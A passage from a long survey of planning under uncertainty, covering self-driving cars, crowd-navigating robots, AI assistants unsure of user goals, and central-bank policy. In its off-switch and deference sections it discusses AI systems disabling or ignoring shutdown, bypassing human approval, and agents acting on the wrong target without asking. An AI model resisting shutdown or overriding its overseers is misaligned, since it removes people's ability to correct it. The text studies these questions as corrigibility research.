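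Safety is a second defence of probing, but in these simulations it is a weaker one than saving time and completing manoeuvres. Hu and Fisac's trials suggest that a car which never probes can be dangerous, but the planners that crashed did so because they went ahead without checking. Wang and colleagues' fixed-margin planner didn't probe either, and it crashed least of all. A car can therefore be safe without probing if its passengers will accept a delay. However, in about one manoeuvre in eight, the fixed-margin car neither finished nor crashed, and a car that stops in live traffic may create dangers that the simulation didn't measure.

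Gentler probes would partly answer the objection. The car in the 2016 study could only steer, accelerate and brake, so it could probe a driver only by moving. A planner could first use a turn signal to request room without taking any space from the driver.

### Drivers who do not fit the model

Every method here relies on a model of how each kind of driver responds. If the model is wrong, a probe can make the car more confident in a false conclusion. Wang and colleagues' planner is especially vulnerable to this problem. Its clarity rises as the variance falls, but it calculates the variance from the cars' positions and the sensor noise, without directly checking whether the driver's behaviour fits the model. The car could therefore have high clarity and a smaller safety margin even when the driver matches none of the expected patterns. The planner's performance guarantee doesn't cover this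 case, because it requires the variance to reflect the true error.

The simulations rarely test for this. Hu and Fisac used the same game-theoretic method to simulate drivers and to build their planner's model of them. Chakravarty and colleagues' simulated drivers react predictably to every probe. These experiments can still show that expecting to learn helps when the model is roughly right, because the competing planners faced the same drivers, but their crash rates are little evidence about real roads. The 2016 study tested the model on real people, and it was accurate enough to distinguish attentive drivers from distracted ones, but they were in a simulator, where a collision couldn't hurt them.

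Hu and Fisac describe a safety filter that does not rely on the driver model. It takes over when the planner's action could lead to a collision, based only on what the two vehicles are physically able to do. They did not use it in their trials, where avoiding collisions was a strong preference that the planner could override. The filter can guarantee safety if random disturbances stay within known limits. But it has to allow for anything the driver might do, so when the cars are close together it may block a nudge that would have shown what the driver intended.

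## A robot crossing a crowd

A self-driving car usually has to predict only one or two drivers at a time, and it can make a small move to test how a driver reacts. A robot in a busy hallway has to predict dozens of people at once. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) named a common failure in this setting the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres, although a way through usually exists.

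### Forecasts that fill a corridor

Suppose a robot predicts how far to the left or right a walker will be, and each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total error grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 16 steps it is 0.3 × √16 = 1.2 metres. A band of two standard deviations on either side of the prediction covers about 95% of outcomes. For a single walker, that band is 4.8 metres wide, enough to fill most corridors.

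The band is that wide only when predicted from the present moment. Long before the 16th step, the robot will have seen where the walker went, and the error since its last observation will be closer to 0.3 metres. But many planners search for a single path that is safe against the whole forecast, follow the start of it, and then replan. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes one remedy from the control engineer Noel Du Toit, whose planner accounts for future observations and so keeps the predicted spread at the level of the sensor noise.

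Doubt about where a walker is going produces a different forecast. Suppose the walker is heading for one of two doors and drifts 0.15 metres towards it with each step. After 16 steps the walker will be 2.4 metres to the left or right, with an error of 0.3 metres in each case. The forecast is two bands, each 1.2 metres wide, with a gap of 3.6 metres between them. The robot can drive through the gap, or watch the walker for a few more steps and rule out one of the bands.

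A planner that redrew the destination at every step would predict that the drifts cancel, leaving the walker in a band 2.7 metres wide in the middle of the gap. It would give less than a 1% chance to the two places where the walker could actually end up. Treating ignorance as noise can therefore lead a planner to reject a safe path and accept a dangerous one.

### Exact forecasts and a blocked path

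Trautman and Krause's main point is that better forecasts of each person are not enough. If four people, each 0.6 metres across, walk side by side down a corridor 4 metres wide, they leave five gaps of 0.32 metres. A robot 0.5 metres wide doesn't fit through any of them, even if it forecasts each person's path with no uncertainty. Yet a person coming the other way would walk straight at the group and get through, because two people next to each other would each move over by 15 centimetres.

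Trautman gives a general version of the argument. Even a robot that knows everyone's path exactly can use only the space those paths leave. As more people cross the same floor, that space shrinks and even the best route gets worse. Uncertainty adds to the problem because the robot must also consider places where somebody might be. Learning doesn't help either. Trautman and Patel argue in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* that even the optimal solution of the MDP freezes in a severe crowd, because it cannot do better than a plan made with perfect foresight. These arguments all assume that people would take the same paths whatever the robot did, an assumption Trautman and Krause reject.

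They go too far when they write that individual prediction and its uncertainty have "little to do with the frozen robot problem". Trautman accepts in his thesis that tighter forecasts work if the crowd is sparse enough. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also lists both the explosion of uncertainty and the lack of a cooperation model as causes of freezing.

A robot can therefore freeze because its forecasts are too noisy, because it does not learn where people are going, or because it does not model how it and the people around it respond to each other. Tracking people better and accounting for future sightings when planning reduce the noise, and keeping a belief about each person's destination lets the robot learn where people are going. In a dense crowd, the robot still will not get through unless it also expects people to make room.

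### The robot as a member of the crowd

Trautman and Krause's remedy is called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over smooth curves, here the paths a person might walk. The planner starts with a separate forecast for each person and one for the robot, whose destination it knows. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair of agents at every moment:

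1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two agents, h sets how much room they keep, and α, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets how strongly they avoid each other. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two agents are in the same place, 0.40 when they are h apart, and 0.99 when they are 3h apart.

Suppose the robot and a walker are heading straight at each other. In the separate forecasts, the most probable paths are straight lines, but together they end in a collision, so that combination loses nearly all its weight. If both swerve a little, each path is slightly less probable on its own, but the combination keeps its weight because it avoids the collision. The planner looks for the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of the robot's path, and then plans again.

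Trautman considered predicting how people would respond to each path the robot might take, but rejected the idea because if the model assumes that everyone gives way, any path looks safe, and the robot becomes obnoxious and possibly dangerous. This objection is fair against such a model, but it has less force against the car planners of the previous section, which also predict responses and allow for drivers who do not give way.

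A weakness of the method is that the robot relies on the single most probable future. This is close to certainty equivalence, because the plan can depend on a person stepping aside when that is only probable. Trautman answers that as the robot gets closer to someone who isn't yielding, the evidence outweighs the assumption and the robot goes around them. But α is the same for everyone and never changes, so the robot doesn't learn that a particular person rarely gives way. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) objects that hand-made rules based on distance fail in complex crowds, and learns the interaction from data instead.

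Trautman first tried the planner on video of a crowd outside a university building in Zurich, giving it the start and destination of a real pedestrian. Over ten runs, its paths averaged 370 pixels long, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner without cooperation. However, the people in the video had made room for the pedestrian, so the test could show that the planner expected the opening but not that people would make one for a robot.

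### Lunchtime at Caltech

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria. The robot had to travel 6 metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain while five to thirty people got their lunch. Signs at the doors warned of a robot, but nobody received instructions. People had failed to notice an earlier, slimmer version, so the researchers gave the robot a torso-sized frame, a sun hat and a tablet for a face. Its top speed was 0.3 metres per second, so a run took at least 20 seconds. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, and the planner received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

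An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The researchers counted those runs as unsafe. Over three months they collected 488 runs with four planners and with people driving the robot by remote control.

| Who or what steered | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, at matched crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative planner, several possible goals per person | 126 | 63% | 63% |
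| Cooperative planner, one goal per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative planner, several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% | 32% |
| Reactive planner | 80 | None | None |
| Human driver | 85 | None | None |

Trautman and colleagues report the first set of percentages and conclude that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. But the noncooperative planner faced denser crowds. About 46% of its runs took place at densities above roughly half a person per square metre, compared with 19% for the best cooperative planner. The last column weights each planner's results to match the noncooperative planner's mix of densities. This lowers the ratio to about two, which is still large, though some of the densest groups contain only a handful of runs.

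The comparison isolates the effect of cooperation fairly well. The noncooperative planner used the same model of people's goals as the best cooperative planner. Because it planned around each person's most probable path and ignored the spread, excess noise can't explain its failures. It often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd, and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do that safely. In an open space, the planner might have been less unsafe and just slower.

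The two cooperative planners differed in how they treated people's goals. The simpler one assumed a single known destination for each person. The other used popular spots in the cafeteria as possible destinations and gave more weight to those that best explained a person's track so far. At matched densities, accounting for uncertainty about goals lowered the unsafe rate from 42% to 32%, a much smaller gain than the one from modelling cooperation, and didn't noticeably shorten the robot's journeys.

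The reactive planner drove straight towards the goal, looked half a second ahead, and slowed down or stopped if a collision was too likely. It was never unsafe, but in crowds above 0.55 people per square metre it literally froze and waited for the room to empty. The noncooperative planner's successful runs were fairly quick, mainly because it tended to finish only when the crowd had left an opening.

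At most densities, the best cooperative planner was nearly as fast as the human drivers. But above about 0.8 people per square metre, all five of the planner's runs ended in an emergency stop, while the human drivers never needed one. The paper's abstract describes the two as comparable near one person per square metre, which can only be true of speed.

Trautman designed the cooperative planner and also operated the robot. He walked within a few metres of it and decided when to stop it, knowing which planner was running. People may have made room for him as well as for the robot. He tried to behave the same way in every run, which should limit the effect on the comparison. An independent judge would still have made the unsafe rates more convincing.

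### When a wider forecast is right

Even when a robot has learned a person's goal, its forecasts can still be too confident. Suppose someone walking towards a known door steps aside to avoid spilled coffee that the robot can't see. None of the robot's candidate goals explains the movement, so updating their probabilities won't give a good forecast.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that widens its forecast when a person doesn't move as its model predicted. The model makes the probability of each movement proportional to exp(βQ), where Q measures how well the movement serves the person's presumed goal. If β is high, the person should walk almost straight to the goal, and if it is zero, every movement is equally likely. Fisac and colleagues treat β as how far the robot should trust its model,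 whereas researchers usually interpret it as how rational the person is. The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates that belief with every step it sees the person take.

Suppose the model is either trustworthy or not, and a sidestep has a probability of 1% if it is and 20% if it isn't. The robot starts 90% sure that the model is trustworthy. One sidestep lowers that to 31%, and a second lowers it to about 2%. The forecast spreads out as confidence falls, so the robot keeps its distance. The robot gradually discounts old evidence, so its confidence can return once the person walks normally again.

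This combines both treatments of uncertainty. The robot treats the person's movements as noise when it can't explain them, but it learns how much noise to expect. The self-driving car had no such check, and its safety margin shrank even around drivers who fitted none of its patterns.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the room. They compared the adaptive forecast with one that always relied on the model and one that rarely did. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three performed about equally well. When people walked around a spill, the adaptive quadcopter stayed further from them than the other two did and also arrived sooner. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, the adaptive quadcopter stayed about as far from them as the other two did and arrived several seconds sooner.

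Recorded walkers can't respond to a quadcopter, so the experiment doesn't test cooperation. Fisac and colleagues deliberately assumed that the person would not react, which is a cautious choice with one person in a room. With many people, the same assumption can lead to predicted positions that cover the floor.

### Hidden goals in current planners

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts the zones in which a robot would freeze and steers it around them, which helps only if there is a way around. The paper reports over 80% less freezing in difficult scenes.

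*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) extends the adaptive forecast to several people with hidden goals. For each person, the robot keeps a joint belief about the destination and β. It then simulates 8,192 possible walks over the next three seconds. Each walk keeps one destination and one β throughout, so when the robot is unsure which of two doors a person is heading for, the walks correctly form two bands. But the forecast does not account for what the robot will learn during those three seconds.

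In trials with up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, the forecasts covered most of the free floor and the robot became too conservative. Even with five people, the density was only about 0.1 people per square metre, far below the densities at which the cafeteria planners struggled. Lu and colleagues responded by ruling out fast movement for anyone standing still, and the robot could then travel at a typical speed of 0.7 metres per second with one planner and up to 1.1 with another. They also saw some near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people who did not move as the model predicted.

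*Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (Gupta, Aladum and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards belief-space planning. Its simulated robot has to catch up with a moving person in a crowd. The robot keeps a belief about which of four corners each nearby walker is heading for, and searches a tree of possible observations, much like Hu and Fisac's scenario tree. To keep the search manageable, the tree includes only the six nearest people.

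Gupta and colleagues compared three versions of the planner with the same beliefs and the same computing time. With 200 people present, the version that chose both steering and speed reached its target without coming too close to anyone in 97% of trials. The other two, which fixed a path before each search and could then vary only their speed along it, did so in 66% and 44% of trials. They also spent more time standing still and braked suddenly more often. A robot that can only slow down when its path is blocked can therefore hesitate even with a good belief about people's goals.

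These results don't show that freezing is solved. The simulated crowd had 200 people in a square 50 metres across, or 0.08 per square metre, which is sparser than the crowd in Lu and colleagues' room. The simulated walkers headed straight for their corners and never made way. Lu and colleagues also left cooperation out of their forecasts, although they noticed that real people often changed course in response to the robot.

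## An AI assistant unsure what its user wants

The robots and cars in the earlier sections knew their goals but were unsure how people would behave. An AI assistant is often unsure of its goal, because it is meant to do what its user wants and the user has not fully explained what that is. It can treat this uncertainty as noise or as ignorance of a fixed fact it could learn, and in one important case both approaches lead to the same plan.

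### When the average reward is enough

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used Bayes' rule to infer an expert's reward function from the expert's actions. Their program assigns a probability to each possible reward function, then chooses a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. They proved that the best policy is the one that would be best if the average reward function were the true one.

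The proof rests on the fact that the value of a policy π is linear in the rewards:

V = w(π) · R

Here R lists the reward in each state, and w(π) lists the expected number of visits to each state under policy π, with later visits discounted. The visits depend on the policy and how the world works, but not on the reward. The expected value is therefore w(π) multiplied by the average of R, whether the reward is fixed and unknown or redrawn at every step.

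Averaging over unknown transitions can mislead a planner, as it did with the locked door, because transition probabilities multiply from step to step. Rewards are only added up, so the planner needs only their average.

The result fails when the planner can learn about the reward while it acts. The states it visits can then depend on what it learns, so w is no longer independent of R. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that arguments for ignoring reward uncertainty all assume that no further evidence will arrive.

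Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a contract to Alex, and the address book contains two people with that name. The assistant puts the odds at 60 to 40. Choosing the right Alex is worth +1 and the wrong one −1, so sending the contract to the likelier Alex is worth 0.2 on average. Asking the user first guarantees the right choice but subtracts 0.1 for the user's time, so it is worth 0.9. If the assistant treated the user's wish as noise, it would expect the wish to be redrawn after the reply. It would still have only a 60% chance of being right, so it would value asking at 0.1, less than sending the contract without asking.

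With these payoffs, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 95% sure. If the penalty for sending the contract to the wrong person were 10 instead of 1, it should ask unless it is more than 99% sure. If the user names the wrong Alex one time in five, the expected payoff of asking is 0.5. If the user does so two times in five or more, the reply gives the assistant no reason to change its choice, so asking only lowers its expected payoff.

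Watching the user is sometimes an alternative to asking that takes no extra effort, but it can leave doubts however carefully the assistant reads the user's behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what an assistant can infer from an action that is best for more than one goal. Suppose a person who wants tea always switches on the kettle, while someone who wants any hot drink is equally likely to switch on the kettle or the coffee machine. If the two goals start out equally likely, seeing the person switch on the kettle raises the probability of tea only from one-half to two-thirds, even if the person never makes a mistake.

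### The off-switch game

In an assistance game, a person and a machine both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward depends on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game, a very small assistance game, to study whether a machine would let a person turn it off. A machine considering an act can take it at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the act and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

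Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%, and the human knows which value is correct. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human allows the act when it is good and prevents it when it is bad.

The robot expects the human to switch it off 40% of the time. If it treated that as a random event unrelated to what the human wants, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that for any fixed probability of being switched off, the value of waiting lies between the values of acting and shutting down, so waiting can never beat the better of the two. The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it treats the human's decision as evidence about what the human wants.

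If the human is rational and knows the act's worth, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the act could turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore the value of the human's information, which shrinks as the robot becomes surer. At 60% confidence that the act is good, waiting is worth 4 more than acting. At 99%, the difference is only 0.1, so even a small drawback to consulting the human would cancel the advantage.

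### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose the robot believes with probability p that the act is good, where p is above one half, and the human judges the act correctly with probability q. Acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p + q − 1), so the robot should wait only if q is greater than p. If the human is right 90% of the time, a robot that is 60% sure expects to earn 5 by waiting and 2 by acting. A robot that is 99% sure expects to earn 8.9 by waiting and 9.8 by acting, so it overrides the human.

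People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this. If the robot's belief about the act's worth is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the act, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the act's worth, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions closely track the act's worth. The second is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

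*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) concludes that when the human is not perfectly rational, a robot will stay under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the human wants. This is consistent with the simple rule above, under which a robot with p equal to 1 never waits for a human who sometimes errs.

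In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra doubt made the robot more willing to wait but worse at picking out actions worth proposing, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Information that only one side has

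The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that a robot can have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational human. In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0.

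| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. The person refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, so the pair earns 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person can then approve modern code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which raises the average to 1.75.

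If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, it could always defer and the pair would earn 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, makes the assistant defer less often under the best joint plan. The joint payoff never falls, so the assistant still serves the human's interests. However, people may want an off switch in case the assistant's design is wrong, and the game assumes that it isn't.

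### Whether deference lasts

*The problem of 'fully updated deference'*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that uncertainty can't keep a capable AI under human control. An AI that is unsure of its goal, and believes that humans know it, would do better to keep running, learn what it needs by observing people, and then pursue the goal itself than to let itself be switched off. If it foresees this, it has a reason from the start to resist being switched off.

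Suppose the human in the off-switch game is right 90% of the time, so waiting is worth 5. If the robot can disable the switch, learn for certain what the act is worth without losing any value, and only then decide, it earns 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the human's decision the robot's only source of information in their game, and they warn that other sources might give the robot a reason to disable the switch.

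Designers might try to give the AI a doubt that no evidence could resolve. The MIRI essay argues that the AI would then average over the remaining possibilities and act as if it had a fixed goal, as in Ramachandran and Amir's result.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records a short debate on this between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell replied that continuing to run is also an act the human might object to, so an uncertain AI should ask permission for that too, unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. He also argued that an AI could become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had given every better goal zero probability. If the AI's final goal were slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, he said, they would probably be much better off than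 without the AI.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. For any learning rule anyone can currently write down, he expects the average goal at that point to be far from what people want. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is ultimately about whether the AI could form a wrong model of human wishes that no evidence would correct.

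*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error could make a robot ignore instructions to shut down, even before it has learned anything. A risky plan is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, while a safe plan is worth 1. In one robot in ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. That robot calculates that the risky plan is worth 2 or 54, both better than the safe plan or shutting down, so no instruction can change its choice. Across all robots, this causes the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the robots can gain in the remaining cases.

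In Carey's example, programming the robot to obey a shutdown instruction raises the average to 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the situation in which it would have to obey if it can find a way to do so.

Russell is right that an AI with a good prior loses its reason to defer only as it learns what people want, and by then an off switch matters less. But people want an off switch mainly in case the prior or the code is wrong, and in that case the AI may stop deferring while it is still badly mistaken. Some researchers therefore look for an incentive to defer that does not depend on the AI's uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi gives the AI a small set of separate goals in strict order of priority, so no gain in usefulness can outweigh keeping the off switch working.

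### Whether language models ask

Language models now carry out long tasks with tools, often from incomplete instructions. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks with complete instructions and wrote six incomplete versions of each. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task without breaking any of its rules.

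| Problem with the instructions | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents that asked a question got no reply, so some of the unfinished runs were sensible pauses. The last column gives the estimated result if every agent that asked had received complete instructions. The estimate is still far below 76.5% because agents seldom asked: on average, they did so in 8.5% to 10.7% of incomplete tasks in three harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth.

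Agents were best at recognising that they had no goal. In those runs, they must have asked at least 24% of the time to produce the estimated gain. When the rules were missing, they usually finished the job but broke a rule they hadn't been told about. Agents don't deserve blame for all of these failures, because a planner can work out the value of a question only about possibilities it has thought of, and a missing rule leaves no obvious gap in the instructions.

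An agent should also ask more readily when a mistake would do more damage, as in the contract example. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether agents do this, using 2,208 instructions for routine operations such as deleting old files or rolling back a release. The agents ran on smaller or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and could act without confirmation. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it would spread to shared systems and be irreversible.

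Depending on the model and harness, 56% to 68% of the runs in which agents acted affected the wrong object or went further than necessary. The main cause was an unclear target. The share of actions that were correct and stayed within bounds fell from 68% when the instruction named exactly one object to 9% when the description was vaguest. The agents usually picked a plausible object and acted as if it were the right one, which is certainty equivalence.

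Agents asked in anywhere from 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. The harness made a large difference. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that the first harness made asking an obvious option by providing a tool for it.

### The cost of asking too often

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 on tasks with important details removed. Agents had a tool for asking questions, which a simulated user answered. The table shows how often an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 100 tasks that involved many tools.

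| Model | Asked | Success without asking | Success with asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

In the first set of tasks, asking the user questions helped every model. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. On software repairs, however, asking often helped. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and improved from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet asked in only 11% and stayed at 79%.

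The agents did adjust how much they asked when told how available the user was. In a separate test on the tool tasks, Sonnet asked 266 questions when told that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was very busy. The questions raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. The 142 extra questions therefore added much less per question than the first 124.

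Too many questions can also harm the work itself. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, because the replies added irrelevant or unusable information. A model trained to ask relevant questions that the user could answer matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

### Choosing the questions

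Simply telling a model to ask when it is unsure does not work well. In experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models told to do this either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to bring out the missing detail. Li and colleagues instead trained a model with two rewards. One depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and the other on whether the request was ambiguous. The first resembles the information reward that made a self-driving car nudge towards other drivers.

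An assistant also needs to identify the source of its uncertainty. A shopping agent may have low confidence because many products look alike, or because the user asked for a shirt without giving a size. It should ask the user a question only in the second case. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had models report their confidence in the next action and their doubt about the request as separate numbers, and ask for clarification when the doubt was high enough. On household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details, this method scored 73% higher than a single confidence score on a combined measure of asking when needed and not asking otherwise.

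*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) adds the condition that a question should be likely to improve the agent's use of its tools, as well as reduce its doubt about the goal. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, apply the same idea with an exact calculation. Their system plans a drone's route with the help of a human operator. If the operator asks it to take medicine to an injured person, the drone may not know whether it can fly past a fire, a net and some smoke. The planner lists the routes that would be best under different answers, then chooses the next set of questions U by minimising

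λ₁ + |U|λ₂ + expected cost of any later questions

Here λ₁ is the penalty for interrupting the operator, and λ₂ is the penalty for checking each object. Choosing questions this way is belief-space planning, because the last term depends on what the planner will know after each possible reply. In the example, the drone asks about the fire and the smoke and leaves the net for later, since the first answers will probably determine the route. It never asks about a box that is not on any of the best routes.

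The method reduced the burden of interaction by 51.9% while the drone still completed every task, but the drone keeps asking until only one route remains, even if the alternative is just a few metres longer. A full belief-space planner would also weigh the burden of each question against the consequences of flying the wrong route. The calculation works because the drone has only a few uncertain objects, each either passable or not, whereas a language model has no comparable list of everything a user might have meant.

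### When disagreement counts as noise

Companies also have to decide what a model should do when it doesn't ask. They usually show people pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which one they will prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The standard formula gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B at

1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

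Everyone shares the same scores, so the formula treats any disagreement between people as random error.

Suppose 60% of users always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer detailed ones. The reward model will score short answers about 0.4 higher, exactly as it would if every user chose short answers 60% of the time at random. In both cases, a new user has a 60% chance of choosing a short answer first. But asking that user which kind they prefer helps only if preferences are fixed, in which case one question is enough to give them the right kind of answer from then on.

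The pooled scores may not reflect the average reward, which would be the right guide if the assistant could learn nothing about individual users. Suppose short answers are worth 1 point more to the users who prefer them, and detailed answers are worth 10 points more to the rest. Detailed answers are better on average by 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 points, but the reward model still scores short ones higher, because it learns from how many people prefer each answer, not how strongly they prefer it.

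Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which depends on how often each answer beats a randomly chosen alternative. In their example, a chatbot advises college applicants, most of whom come from richer families and prefer other information to details of a grant for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave out the grant, even though a minority of users badly need to know about it.

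Their remedy is to have the system learn a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that people may disagree about the answer, and the system can then choose one that few people would rate very badly. This made language models harder to trick into giving harmful answers when the training data mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. But the range does not show which users prefer which answers.

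In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar and colleagues (2024) infer a hidden description of each user from a few of that person's choices. In effect, they treat differences between users' choices as evidence of different types of user rather than as noise. Their method can also probe a new user's preferences by selecting the comparisons that would reveal most about that person.

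An assistant that played a full assistance game would choose its questions and actions together, taking into account that it doesn't know the user's goal. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first method to do this at scale. It helped people in Minecraft, in a setting with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

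## A central bank that does not know the strength of its policy

Unlike an AI assistant, which can often ask its user what they want, a central bank cannot ask anyone how strongly the economy will respond to a change in interest rates. It can only change rates and observe inflation and unemployment, which many other things also affect. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, and several have calculated how much a bank would gain by setting rates partly to learn how the economy responds.

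### Brainard's cautious rule

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, found that a policymaker who is unsure how strong a policy is should use it differently from one who knows. Suppose a bank wants inflation to fall by y* percentage points. If it raises interest rates by u points, inflation falls by

y = bu + e

Here b is the strength of the policy, with mean b̄ and variance σ², and e is an unrelated shock that averages zero. The bank wants to keep the squared miss, (y − y*)², as small as possible. Its expected value is

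(b̄u − y*)² + σ²u² + variance of e

The first term is zero if the bank aims straight at its target. The second is the risk that the policy itself adds, which grows with the square of the move. The sum is smallest at

u = b̄y* / (b̄² + σ²)

This is the cautious push from the first section, without the penalty for effort. If b̄ is 1, σ is 0.5 and y* is 1, the best move is 0.8, whereas certainty equivalence would give 1. The smaller move leaves inflation 0.2 points too high on average, but its expected loss is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the larger move, before counting the shock, which adds the same amount to both.

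The variance of the shock does not appear in the rule, so a bank that knew b and was unsure only about e could act as if it were certain. Policymakers in economists' models often do this. The Bank of England's *monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999) points out that this assumes uncertainty takes only one particular form.

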